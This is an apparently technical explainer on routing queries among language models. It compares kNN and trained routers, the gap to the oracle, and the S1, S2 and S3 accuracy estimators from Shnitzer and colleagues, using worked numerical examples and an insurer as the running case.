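Lu, Zhang and colleagues count a query as hard if no more than three models answer it correctly, or no more than 30 percent of the pool when the pool is large. Their figures exclude queries that every model fails, which don't affect the gap to the oracle. On Nine-by-30k, hard queries made up 14.0 percent of the test set. Averaged over twelve routers, accuracy was 66.4 points below the oracle on hard queries and 7.3 points below it on easy ones. Hard queries therefore contributed 9.3 points (14.0 percent of 66.4), or about 65 percent of the total gap. Across the five benchmarks, they accounted for 53 to 81 percent of the gap.

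Some of this concentration follows from arithmetic. If only one to three of nine models can answer a question, a router that chooses at random will be right at most a third of the time, so the gap on hard queries has to be large. kNN's accuracy on these queries is more informative. It was 34 percent on Nine-by-30k, barely above the most that random choice could achieve, and the median trained router's was 33 percent.

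The routers' choices are further evidence. The routers picked each model about as often on hard queries as on all queries, and they strongly favoured the model with the highest overall accuracy. But on hard queries, the correct answers were spread much more evenly across the models.

The routers may still be well designed. If nothing in a question's wording indicates that the strongest model will fail on it, choosing that model is the best decision. Even a perfect router limited to the query text would then behave in much the same way and miss most of the hard queries.

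On CARROT/SPROUT, some pairs of routers on the plateau chose different models for 70 percent of the queries, yet the median difference in accuracy between two routers was 0.27 points. When two routers disagreed, their chosen models were usually both right or both wrong. Exactly one was right in only 10 to 23 percent of disagreements, depending on the benchmark, and each router had chosen the correct model in about half of those cases.

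### More records and larger encoders

The plateau might simply be due to a lack of data. To test this, Lu, Zhang and colleagues built Nine-by-300k, which has the same nine models and 5,000 test queries as Nine-by-30k but 302,371 labelled training queries instead of 23,027. It required about 2.8 million graded answers. They also tried an encoder three times as large, and tried fine-tuning the encoder by training it together with the router instead of leaving it unchanged.

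The table shows the average accuracy of eight trained routers.

| Change | Average accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.14 | |
| Larger encoder | 68.27 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.56 | 0.42 |
| More data | 68.61 | 0.47 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 69.33 | 1.19 |
| All three | 69.38 | 1.24 |

Combining more data with fine-tuning improved the routers by more than the sum of the separate gains, probably because a large network needs many examples to learn which features of a question matter. The larger encoder added almost nothing. With all three changes, the routers were still 13.27 points below the oracle on average.

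kNN has nothing to fine-tune, but it also gained from more data and the larger encoder. With k = 750, it reached 69.38 percent, the same as the average of the eight fine-tuned routers. The best fine-tuned routers did beat kNN on CARROT/SPROUT and EmbedLLM, by 0.14 and 0.17 points. For an owner who would have to train a network again whenever the pool changed, these gains are hardly worth the trouble.

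The small gain from adding records fits the geometry of neighbour search. If the embeddings vary in ten independent directions, thirteen times as many records bring the nearest neighbours only about 23 percent closer. If the insurer had already graded some 20,000 answers per model, it would probably gain more by improving the pool than by grading another 280,000.

### How much of the oracle gap is luck

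Part of the query oracle's lead comes from chance successes that no router could have predicted. To measure that part, Lu, Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers from each model to each of the 5,000 test queries and used the majority result as the label. Oracle accuracy fell from 0.827 to 0.817. The best router's accuracy was 0.684, so its gap to the oracle shrank only from 14.3 to 13.3 points.

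If luck dominated, the oracle's score would fall sharply when labels came from a majority of answers instead of a single answer. Suppose nine models each had an independent 30 percent chance of answering each question correctly. The single-answer oracle would score 96 percent, because at least one of the nine would usually be right. The majority-label oracle would score only 35 percent, if a majority means at least six correct answers out of ten. Nine-by-30k shows no fall close to this size, so most of its gap comes from real, repeatable differences between the models.

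The test can't show exactly how much of the gap luck explains, because majority labels also round probabilities up. Suppose one model has a 70 percent chance on a question that all the others always fail. A router that asks this model once succeeds 70 percent of the time, but the majority label marks the model correct 85 percent of the time. This rounding can hide some of the luck that the majority vote removes. The best router's 0.684 also comes from single answers, so the 13.3-point gap is between two different kinds of score. A fairer limit would average, over all queries, the highest share of correct answers that any model achieved on each query. It would still be slightly too high, because the highest of nine noisy shares tends to overstate the true one.

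Repeatable differences can be unpredictable too. If a model always multiplies 17 by 24 correctly and always fails on 17 by 26, this counts as an opportunity for routing under majority labels, but a router can't tell from the wording which question the model will get right. Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that routers will need more than the query, such as the beginning of a model's answer. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't establish it, since all their routers used only the query text.

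### Newer models

Many of these results come from old models. RouterBench includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and most of the models in Li's text benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024. Nine-by-30k includes newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

LLMRouterBench offers two more pools from 2025. One is the thirteen leading models described in the first section, and the other is twenty small models of about 7 billion parameters each, tested on 15 datasets. Li and colleagues used 70 percent of the questions for training and 30 percent for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. They didn't test kNN, and the closest method they tested was a clustering router with 64 clusters.

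| Test accuracy (%) | Twenty small models | Thirteen leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| Best single model | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Clustering router | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Dataset oracle | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Query oracle | 91.6 | 85.7 |

The pattern is the same as in the older pools. Among the small models, clustering scored 71.94 percent and a trained router with about 14 billion adjustable parameters scored 71.88 percent. The query oracle scored about 20 points higher than both. On queries that at most three of the twenty models answered correctly, clustering picked a correct model only 24.6 percent of the time, though this was better than random choice, which would have succeeded at most 15 percent of the time.

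In both pools the clustering router came within about a point of the dataset oracle, which suggests that most of its gain comes from recognising the kind of question. In the pool of leading models, the router beat GPT-5 by 2.6 points on average. Of those points, 1.9 came from SWE-Bench, the software repair benchmark, where it scored 35.2 percent against GPT-5's 16.7. It also did better on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on ArenaHard, which tests instruction following. On the other seven datasets it was slightly worse than GPT-5.

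SWE-Bench tasks are unlike anything else in the records, so any reasonable encoder will group them together. But on SimpleQA the router scored 57.6 percent, three points above the dataset oracle, so it was also using some helpful differences between questions within a dataset.

Answering the test questions with the clustering router cost about $133, slightly more than the $126 for GPT-5 alone. The retrieval routers that Zhao and colleagues ran on the same records scored about eight points lower but cost less than half as much, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

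Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the size of the gains will change with each new pool. Simple routers have matched complex ones in every pool tested so far, from the models of 2023 to those of 2025, so that finding is more likely to hold for new pools.

### When routing has anything to gain

Routing can improve accuracy only if the models fail on different queries. When Lu, Zhang and colleagues kept only the queries that at least half of the models answered correctly, the gap between the best router and the oracle fell from 30.5 to 4.6 points on EmbedLLM and from 11.3 to 2.8 on RouterBench.

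Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, propose a measure of how differently the models in a pool behave. It treats each model's scores on a set of questions as a list of numbers and takes the cosine distance between two lists as the distance between the models. It then groups the models at every possible distance threshold h, joining two groups when their closest members are within h of each other. At each threshold it computes the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of models in group i. Diversity is the total over all thresholds:

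HSE = ∫ H(h) dh

HSE stands for hierarchic social entropy, a measure that Tucker Balch devised in 2000 for groups of robots. Three identical models score 0. The maximum for three models is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585, which they reach when each answers only a question the other two fail. Dividing by this maximum puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

The three invented models in the first section's table, on maths and contracts, show that HSE can change a great deal while the possible gain from routing stays the same. Model A is at a distance of 0.42 from both B and C, which are at a distance of 1 from each other. Below a threshold of 0.42 the models form three groups, and above it A links them all into one, so HSE is 0.42 × 1.585 = 0.67, or 0.42 of the maximum. Removing A raises HSE to 1, the maximum for two models, but the query oracle still scores six out of six.

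The measure also assigns a model that fails every question the maximum distance from all the others, so adding a useless model can raise a pool's diversity. The gap between the query oracle and the best single model is a more direct guide, although part of it is due to luck. Huot and colleagues found that choosing models for both accuracy and diversity improved routing.

They measured an HSE of 1.62 for the 112 models in EmbedLLM, less than a quarter of the maximum for a pool of that size, so many of the models succeed and fail on much the same questions. About nine well-chosen models capture most of the diversity, and on RouterBench four are enough. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from oracle accuracy, which rose quickly with the first few models and then levelled off. They also found that a small pool of the most accurate models had a higher oracle score than a random pool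 of the same size. The insurer would therefore spend its money better by grading answers from a handful of strong models with different weaknesses than from all eighteen.

### Duplicates and reworded questions

Random splits can make test queries look more familiar than queries would be in use. Huot and colleagues removed about 3,000 of the 36,054 questions in EmbedLLM because they were duplicates or near-duplicates, some differing only in the order of the answer options. If one copy is in the records and another is in the test set, kNN can look up the result for effectively the same question. Leaving such copies in will overstate how well kNN does on new questions, even those from the same dataset.

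The same researchers also tested how rewording affects kNN. They made five variants of each query, with typos, synonyms, changed sentence structure, a full paraphrase or irrelevant padding, and checked whether the router still chose the same model. On pools of invented specialists, each of which answers every question in its own field and none outside it, kNN was accurate on the original questions but nearly random on the variants. A language model that chose from descriptions of the specialists was less accurate than kNN with k = 10 on the original questions in one such pool, but its accuracy fell by less than five points on the variants.

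The invented specialists exaggerate the danger of a small move in the embedding space, because their abilities stop abruptly at the edge of a field. Such a move can send a question to a specialist that is certain to fail, whereas real models' abilities overlap. On the real models in RouterBench, kNN's choices were about as unstable after a typo as after a full paraphrase. Ties may explain part of this. With k set to 1, 3 or 10 and mostly yes-or-no labels, several models often share the top score, and replacing one neighbour can change which model is chosen without changing whether the answer is right.

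## Three estimators of a model's accuracy on an unlabelled dataset

To choose one model for all 5,000 questions, the insurer must estimate S̃(m, d′), the true accuracy of each model m on the insurer's dataset d′. Shnitzer and colleagues propose three scores that estimate this accuracy from the predictions g_m(x) in different ways. With each score, the router ranks the highest-scoring model first.

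### S1: averaging the predicted probabilities

S1 puts the predicted probability g_m(x) where the label should be:

S1(m, d′) = (1/n) · Σᵢ g_m(xᵢ)

If each g_m(x) were the model's true chance of answering x correctly, S1 would differ from the true accuracy only because of random variation in individual answers. Over 5,000 questions, that difference would typically be less than one percentage point.

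Statisticians call the task of estimating the share of positives in an unlabelled set quantification, and S1 is one of its standard methods. Moreo (2025, *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*) notes that S1 is accurate under covariate shift if the classifier is well calibrated. Covariate shift means the mix of inputs changes while the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. Routing nearly meets this condition, because a model's chance of answering a particular question correctly doesn't depend on whether the question comes from a benchmark or the insurer's files, as long as the prompt and grading are the same.

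Calibration is the weak point, because the neighbours of an insurance question are benchmark questions of some other kind.

The average also rests on less evidence than the number of labels suggests. With k = 5, S1 for the insurer averages 25,000 neighbour labels, but the HELM records hold only 9,946 queries, so many of the insurer's questions must share neighbours. If most of them have the same few hundred benchmark queries as neighbours, S1 is close to a weighted average of those queries' labels, and more insurance questions won't make it more reliable.

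### S2: counting yes-or-no predictions

S2 first turns each probability into a yes or a no. The prediction ḡ_m(x) is 1 if g_m(x) exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. S2 is the share of queries with a yes:

S2(m, d′) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ḡ_m(xᵢ)

With t = 0.5 and five neighbours, a yes means that the model answered at least three of the five correctly.

This step is useful because a probability can be badly off and still fall on the right side of the threshold. If a model's true chance on a question is 0.95 and the estimate from the neighbours is 0.6, the estimate is 35 points too low, but both numbers give a yes. Shnitzer and colleagues point out that neural networks often give poor probabilities but good yes-or-no predictions. Their router uses a vote among five neighbours, which may not behave the same way as a neural network.

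Thresholding also loses information, even when the predictor is perfect. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of answering each question correctly, and the predictor estimates this exactly. S1 is 0.6, which is correct, but S2 is 1.0 because every question gets a yes. A model with a 0.4 chance on each question would have an S2 of 0. So S2 tends to exaggerate the differences between models and can't distinguish a narrow yes from a unanimous one.

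### S3: correcting the count

S3 allows for the predictor's mistakes. Let p(d′, m) be the predictor accuracy, the share of queries in d′ on which the yes-or-no prediction for model m is right. Shnitzer and colleagues then assume a simple confidence model. After a yes, model m answers correctly with probability p. After a no, it answers correctly with probability 1 − p, because that is how often the no is wrong. The expected accuracy over the whole dataset is therefore

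S3 = S2 · p + (1 − S2) · (1 − p)

Suppose the predictor gives 600 yeses and 400 noes on 1,000 questions, and p = 0.8. Under the confidence model, the expected number of correct answers is 480 on the questions with a yes and 80 on those with a no, for a total of 560, so S3 is 0.56.

The router has no labels from d′, so it has to estimate p there from how far d′ lies from the benchmark records. The model treats p as the same for every query in the dataset. Shnitzer and colleagues compare this to the usual assumption in linear regression that the errors have the same variance everywhere.

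Rearranging the formula makes its effect easier to see:

S3 = 1/2 + (2p − 1) · (S2 − 1/2)

S3 takes the distance of S2 from one half and multiplies it by 2p − 1. The table shows the result for two models, with S2 values of 0.8 and 0.3.

| Predictor accuracy p | S3 when S2 = 0.8 | S3 when S2 = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
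| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

When every model's p is above 0.5, S3 can rank the models differently from S2 only if p differs between them. If all the models share a p of 0.5, the predictions are no better than coin tosses, and every model gets 0.5 whatever its S2. If the shared p is below 0.5, the order reverses, and the model with fewer yeses gets the higher score. This makes sense if the predictor is wrong more often than right. But if the true p is 0.55 and the router estimates 0.45, the correction turns weak evidence for a model into weak evidence against it.

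When p is above one half, S3 always lies between 1 − p and p. On the HELM datasets p averaged 0.59, which would keep S3 between 0.41 and 0.59, while the accuracy of the best model for each dataset averaged 0.773. S3 is therefore of little use to an insurer who wants to know how accurate the chosen model will be; it is meant for ranking the models.

The choice of one half as the centre is also arbitrary. In one HELM dataset, models sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, so guessing would succeed about once in 77 tries. On a dataset so hard that every model has an S2 below one half, S3 favours models with unreliable predictors. A model with S2 = 0.4 and p = 0.9 gets 0.42, while a model with S2 = 0.2 and p = 0.55 gets 0.47, because the less reliable predictor moves the second model's score closer to one half.

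### Three scores, three different choices

The scores can disagree completely. The table gives invented neighbour fractions for three models on five queries, with k = 5 and t = 0.5, and an invented estimate of p for each model.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Query 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Query 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Query 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
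| Query 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Estimated p | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| S1 | 0.52 | **0.64** | 0.60 |
| S2 | **0.80** | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| S3 | 0.53 | 0.46 | **0.56** |

S1 picks model B, which has two unanimous votes in its favour and only narrow votes against it. S2 picks A because this method counts four 3–2 votes as four full yeses. S3 picks C. A has more yeses than C, but with p = 0.55 they are barely more reliable than chance, so A's lead over one half shrinks from 0.30 to 0.03, while C's shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06.

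S2 also depends heavily on the threshold. At t = 0.3 it would pick B, which has fractions above 0.3 on all five queries. At t = 0.7 it would pick C, with three yeses against two for B and none for A. A router's owner who sets t to one half is making a choice that can matter as much as the choice between scores. (Changing t would also change p, so S3 doesn't escape the problem.)

### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

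Wrong predictions come in two kinds. A false positive is a yes for a question that the model gets wrong, and a false negative is a no for a question that it gets right. False positives raise S2 and false negatives lower it, so they cancel out, and S2 is off only by the difference between them:

S2 − S̃ = (share of false positives) − (share of false negatives)

A predictor can therefore make many mistakes and still produce a good count. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. Its 8 false positives and 16 false negatives together moved the estimated rate by only four percentage points.

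The predictor accuracy p reflects only the total number of mistakes, not how many are wrong yeses and how many are wrong noes. S3 assumes that yeses and noes are wrong equally often. When this is false, S3 can be worse than S2 or S1 even if p is exactly right. Suppose a model has a true chance of 0.9 on half of the queries and 0.4 on the other half, and the predictor assigns exactly these probabilities. The true accuracy and S1 are both 0.65. S2 is 0.5, because half of the queries get a yes. The yeses are right 90 percent of the time and the noes 60 percent, so p is 0.75. S3 is also 0.5, as it always is when S2 is 0.5.

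Even the true values of p would not settle the ranking in the worked example. If model A has an S2 of 0.8 and a p of 0.55, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.75, depending on how the mistakes divide between yeses and noes. The range is 0.10 to 0.70 for B and 0.40 to 0.80 for C. Giving the confidence model separate accuracies for yeses and noes would remove this ambiguity, but the router would then have to estimate two numbers for each model.

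Epidemiologists have long used another correction for the same kind of count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. From the share of accepted answers, here S2, the corrected accuracy is

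(S2 + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If q₀ and q₁ both equal p, this formula becomes 1/2 + (S2 − 1/2) / (2p − 1). S3 instead multiplies S2 − 1/2 by 2p − 1, which moves the estimate towards one half rather than away from it. For model C, S3 gives 0.56 and this formula gives 0.67.

S3 is correct if 80 percent of the yes predictions and 80 percent of the no predictions are right. The other formula is correct if 80 percent of the questions the model answers correctly get a yes and 80 percent of those it answers wrongly get a no. Fixed rates of the second kind are natural for a judge who reads a finished answer, because the verdict depends on the answer. Fixed rates of the first kind are more natural for a router's predictor, which reads only the question, before any answer exists. This favours S3, though neither assumption is likely to hold exactly on a new dataset.

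S3 is also preferable in practice when the predictor is weak, because its estimate always stays between 0 and 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction, which divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, becomes unstable when that number is small. For model A it is 0.1, and the corrected accuracy is 3.5, which is impossible. In the study of catalogue recommendations, the correction produced negative rates in three of four cases for one catalogue with only three labels of the rarer kind.

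### Falling back on the best model on average

Because S3 squeezes the scores together, the winner's lead is often small. Shnitzer and colleagues therefore add a fallback rule. Let m₃ be the model with the highest S3 and m* the best model on average over the benchmark datasets. The router picks m₃ only if

P( S̃(m₃, d′) > S̃(m*, d′) ) > η

and otherwise picks m*. They set η = 0.6.

The router estimates this probability by simulation. For each query, it draws a label for m₃ and a label for m* from the confidence model, which gives one simulated accuracy for each model. It repeats this many times and counts how often m₃ has the higher accuracy, with ties counted for m*.

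Suppose A is the best model on average in the worked example, so C (0.56) has to displace A (0.53). The table shows the probability that C beats A for datasets of different sizes, if the proportions of yeses and the values of p stay the same.

| Queries in the dataset | Probability that C beats A | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | A |
| 40 | 0.57 | A |
| 100 | 0.65 | C |
| 500 | 0.85 | C |
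| 5,000 | above 0.999 | C |

With five queries, C is more likely to win than to lose (0.40 against 0.32), but ties are common, and in a tie the rule keeps A. As the dataset grows, random variation in individual answers averages out, and C becomes nearly certain to win because of its three-point lead.

The rule's main weakness is that it treats p as exactly known. In the HELM tests, the estimates of p were wrong by 0.116 on average. Suppose the estimate for model A is 0.55 but the true p is 0.67, an error of about this size. Under the confidence model, A's accuracy is then 0.60, four points above C's, but the simulation with 5,000 queries still gives a probability of almost 1 that C is better.

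The simulation could include this uncertainty by drawing a new value of p for each model in every run. If errors in p are normally distributed, independent between models and have a mean absolute value of 0.116, the probability that C beats A on 5,000 queries drops from above 0.999 to about 0.63. This only just passes the threshold, and no amount of extra unlabelled data would raise it much.

The rule is cautious with small datasets but hardly cautious with large ones. To displace m*, m₃ needs a lead in S3 of about four points on a dataset of 40 queries, but only about a quarter of a point on the insurer's 5,000 questions. Errors in p are no smaller for a large dataset, so the rule gives the insurer almost no protection against them.

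### Why the highest of eighteen scores is too high

Whichever score the router uses, the model it picks usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its score happens to be too high. Economists and statisticians call this problem the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. They studied systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best on a small test. Their formula carries over to a choice between models. Suppose true accuracies vary between models with standard deviation s, the scores have errors with standard deviation e, and both follow normal distributions. The winner's score then overstates its true accuracy, on average, by

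κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are models. It is about 1.03 for four models, 1.77 for sixteen and 1.82 for eighteen.

The average accuracies of the eighteen HELM models have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the errors in the scores are also about 7 points, the top-scoring model will appear 18 points better than average, but only 9 of those points will be real. If the models were all equally good, the top-scoring one would still appear almost 13 points better than average.

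Hu and Tang checked the effect by scoring rewritten instructions on one set of questions and then on others. With 16 questions, the top-scoring instruction kept only 1 to 51 percent of its measured lead over the average instruction.

Errors that affect every model equally don't change which model is chosen. Hu and Tang separate these shared errors from individual ones, and only the individual errors determine which candidate wins by luck. A router scores all the models on the same neighbours. If those neighbours are easier than the insurer's questions, every model's score will be too high by a similar amount, and the ranking can stay the same. The ranking can go wrong when the neighbours inflate some models' scores more than others'.

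More data reduces only some of these errors. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, considers a pool of M models whose chance of success on a query is estimated from k independent answers each. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the highest true chance by at most √(ln M / 2k). For the paper's eleven models and 30 answers each, this bound is 20 percentage points, which Chen considers too loose to use as a correction, but it falls towards zero as k grows. The bound covers only sampling error, and averaging more labels does not reduce the error from looking up the wrong kind of question.

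Despite the winner's curse, the model with the highest score is still the best bet if the errors are equally large for all models, and only its score needs lowering. If some models have noisier scores, those models win too often. S3 helps with this by shrinking the scores of models with a low p, but an error in p also causes an error in S3 that is 2 · S2 − 1 times as large. For a model with an S2 of 0.8, an error of 0.116 in p moves S3 by 7 points. The winner under S3 therefore tends to be a model with many yeses and an overestimated p.

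The fallback rule doesn't allow for any of this. It compares m₃ with m* as if m₃ had been chosen in advance, although m₃ is the highest scorer out of eighteen. A simulated probability of 0.6 is therefore too optimistic about m₃, even before considering the errors in p.

### The theoretical argument for S3

Shnitzer and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect S3 to beat S2. They connect it to meta-learning, in which a system learns from many tasks something that helps with new ones. Here the tasks are the benchmark datasets, and the router learns a yes-or-no predictor ḡ_m shared by all the datasets and an accuracy p(d, m) for each dataset.

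The plain prediction for a single label is ḡ, which is 0 or 1. The shrunken prediction is p when ḡ = 1 and 1 − p when ḡ = 0, so it moves towards one half as p falls. Setting p = 1 gives the plain prediction, so the best choice of p can't have a higher average loss over the benchmark datasets than p = 1 does.

Lemma 4.1 is meant to carry this result from single labels to scores for whole datasets. For a loss of the form ℓ(a, b) = ρ(a − b), it states that

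ℓ(S2, S̃) ≤ E[ ℓ(plain prediction, y) ]

ℓ(S3, S̃) ≤ E[ ℓ(shrunken prediction, y) ]

The right-hand side for S3 is no larger than the one for S2, so Shnitzer and colleagues expect S3 to do better.

The lemma requires ρ to be subadditive, meaning that ρ(a + b) ≤ ρ(a) + ρ(b), and its proof relies on the false claim that subadditive functions are convex. The function √|x| is subadditive but not convex, and the lemma fails for it. For example, if the prediction is always yes and the model is right half of the time, S2 is 1 and S̃ is 0.5, so the left-hand side is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and the right-hand side is 0.5.

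The step needs convexity because it uses Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function). The conclusion holds for the paper's own example, the squared loss ρ(x) = x²/2, which is convex but not subadditive, since ρ(1 + 1) = 2 while ρ(1) + ρ(1) = 1. Replacing "subadditive" with "convex" corrects the lemma.

The repaired lemma still doesn't show that S3 is closer to the truth than S2. It gives each score an upper limit on its error, and S3's smaller limit doesn't mean its error is smaller. For the squared loss, the right-hand sides are (1 − p)/2 for S2 and p(1 − p)/2 for S3. At p = 0.59, these limit the error to 64 points for S2 and 49 for S3. Giving every model a score of 0.5 would be useless for choosing between them, but its error could never exceed 50 points, which is a smaller limit than S2's and almost as small as S3's.

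Counting the mistakes directly gives a tighter limit and reverses the order of S2 and S3. Each wrong prediction changes the count by one, so S2 can't be wrong by more than 1 − p, which is 41 points at p = 0.59. S3 can be wrong by as much as 2p(1 − p), or 48 points, for example when 59 percent of the predictions are yes and all the mistakes are false negatives. The true accuracy is then 1.00, S2 is 0.59 and S3 is 0.52. Such a one-sided pattern is unlikely, and S3 may well be closer on typical datasets, but that doesn't follow from the lemma.

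The argument also applies only to the benchmark datasets, where labels exist and the router can fit p(d, m) to them. On the insurer's dataset, the router has to estimate p, and the inequality isn't guaranteed to hold for estimates. Even on the benchmark datasets, the result is about averages over unlimited queries. Shnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, the extra variance from fitting p could cancel out the gain, and they rely on their experiments, where S3 generally improved on S2. A smaller error also wouldn't guarantee a better choice of model, since the router only has to rank the best model first.

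## Estimating how far to trust the predictor on a new dataset

S3 depends on p(d′, m), the share of the insurer's questions on which the yes-or-no prediction for model m will be right. Measuring this share takes labels, which the insurer doesn't have. But a router's owner can measure it on any benchmark dataset by leaving that dataset out of the records and treating it as new. Shnitzer and colleagues do this for every benchmark dataset and record each one's distance from the others. For a new dataset, they measure its distance from the records and estimate the predictor's accuracy from its accuracy at similar distances.

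### The dataset distance

For a query x, let nn(x) be the average cosine distance from x to its 19 nearest benchmark queries, leaving out queries from x's own dataset. The dataset distance is the average over all n queries in the dataset:

u(d) = (1/n) · Σᵢ nn(xᵢ)

Computing this distance takes only the text encoder and the stored embeddings. It is a one-sided version of the Chamfer distance, a common measure of how far apart two sets of points are. The full version also averages in the other direction, from each benchmark query to the new dataset. Leaving that half out makes sense for a router, because thousands of chemistry questions in the records don't matter if the records also contain questions close to the insurer's.

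The distance depends on the queries and not on the models, so all eighteen models share the same u(d′).

### 4,200 pairs from 28 datasets

In the HELM tests, one of the 29 datasets plays the part of the new one, and the other 28 supply the examples. For each of the 28, the procedure is as follows:

1. Remove the dataset d from the records.
2. Put a small random sample of d's own queries back, with their labels. The sample is a share α of the dataset, and never more than 50 queries.
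3. Compute u(d) and, for each model, the predictor accuracy p(d, m).
4. Repeat with ten random samples for each of fifteen values of α.

This gives 28 × 10 × 15 = 4,200 pairs of distance and accuracy for each model. The labels already exist, so no language model has to answer anything new.

Step 2 supplies pairs at short distances, which 28 very different datasets would otherwise rarely produce. But all 4,200 pairs come from those same 28 datasets, so they provide less evidence than 4,200 independent pairs would. If one of the fifteen values of α is zero, as in the main HELM experiment, its ten repetitions are identical because there is nothing to sample. That leaves only 28 distinct pairs for the insurer's situation, where the records contain none of the new dataset's queries.

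### Reading off the accuracy

To get from the pairs to an estimate, Shnitzer and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel smoother, also known as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. It is a weighted average of the recorded accuracies, in which pairs at distances close to u(d′) count most:

p(d′, m) = Σ_z w_z · p_z(m) / Σ_z w_z, where w_z = exp( −(u(d′) − u_z)² / 2σ² )

The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. They chose 0.09 after some preliminary experiments.

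The table works through an example with five invented pairs for one model and a new dataset at u(d′) = 0.55.

| Distance u_z | Predictor accuracy p_z | Weight w_z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.085 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.857 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.857 |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.249 |

The weights add up to 2.049 and the weighted accuracies to 1.175, so the estimate is 0.57. The pairs at 0.50 and 0.60 contribute most of it, and the pair at 0.20 almost nothing.

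Because u(d′) is the same for every model, so are the weights. One model therefore gets a higher p than another only if the predictor was more accurate for it on benchmark datasets at similar distances. The insurer's questions affect this comparison only through u(d′).

### What an error of 0.116 does to a ranking

The smoother's average error on the held-out HELM datasets is 0.116, about the error one would expect from labelling a dozen of the new questions and checking the predictor on those. Some of this error is unavoidable, because accuracy measured on one of the smallest datasets, with 40 queries, typically differs from its long-run value by about 0.06.

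An error of this size can push a typical p, at 0.59, below one half, where S3 reverses the order of the models.

Even when p stays above one half, the ranking can change. Suppose model X has an S2 of 0.70 and a true p of 0.65, while model Y has an S2 of 0.60 and a true p of 0.75. Using the true p, X scores 0.56 and Y scores 0.55.

| Error in the estimates of p | S3 of X | S3 of Y | Router's choice |
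|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.550 | X |
| X's p too low by 0.116 | 0.514 | 0.550 | Y |
| Y's p too high by 0.116 | 0.560 | 0.573 | Y |
| Both too low by 0.116 | 0.514 | 0.527 | Y |
| Both too high by 0.116 | 0.606 | 0.573 | X |

When both estimates of p are too low by the same amount, the router still switches to Y. The same error in p moves X's score twice as far as Y's, because X's S2 is twice as far from one half. Shared errors are likely because, if a dataset is harder to predict than its distance suggests, the same misleading neighbours will probably affect many models.

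### What the smoother assumes

The smoother gives each model a single p for the whole dataset, but the predictor may be much better on some questions than on others. If it predicts best on the questions that get a yes, S3 will be too low even when the overall p is exact (the problem of unequal mistakes described earlier). The dataset distance u(d) doesn't reflect differences between questions either, since a dataset with half its queries at distance 0.3 and half at 0.7 has the same u(d) as one with every query at 0.5.

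The returned samples cause a different problem. The predictor uses five neighbours, while the distance is calculated from nineteen. If five of a dataset's own questions are back in the records, they could fill all five places for a given question but supply only five of the nineteen distances. The predictor's accuracy then improves a lot while the distance shrinks only moderately. Pairs like this raise the curve at middling distances, so the insurer, with none of its own questions in the records, would get an estimate of p that is too high.

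The smoother also can't extrapolate. In the worked example, datasets at distances 0.90 and 1.00 both get an estimate of 0.45, because nearly all the weight falls on the farthest pair, at 0.70. A straight line through the five pairs would give 0.33 at 0.90, which isn't believable either, since it would mean the predictor is usually wrong. If u(d′) is larger than any distance in the pairs, the owner has no evidence about p.

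This assumes that a closer dataset is easier to predict, but close neighbours can mislead, for instance when questions on the same subject require different skills.

### Distance as a warning signal

Even if the smoother's estimates are rough, u(d′) may help the insurer decide whether to use the router. Shnitzer and colleagues tested this on HELM. For each held-out dataset, they computed the correlation between the eighteen models' S3 scores and their true accuracies. The correlation approached 1 at small distances and sometimes broke down at large ones. S1 and S2 followed a similar pattern.

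They conclude that adding more benchmarks will make routers more reliable, because a new dataset will then more often have a close relative in the records. The HELM result is weaker support for this than it looks. It pools runs with different amounts of the held-out dataset's own labelled queries in the records, and those queries shorten the distance. Some of the improvement at short distances therefore comes from having labels for the target dataset, and the insurer has none for its own. The eighteen models' average accuracies also run from 0.451 to 0.688, so a router could reach a high correlation by telling weak models from strong ones and still choose the wrong model among the top few.

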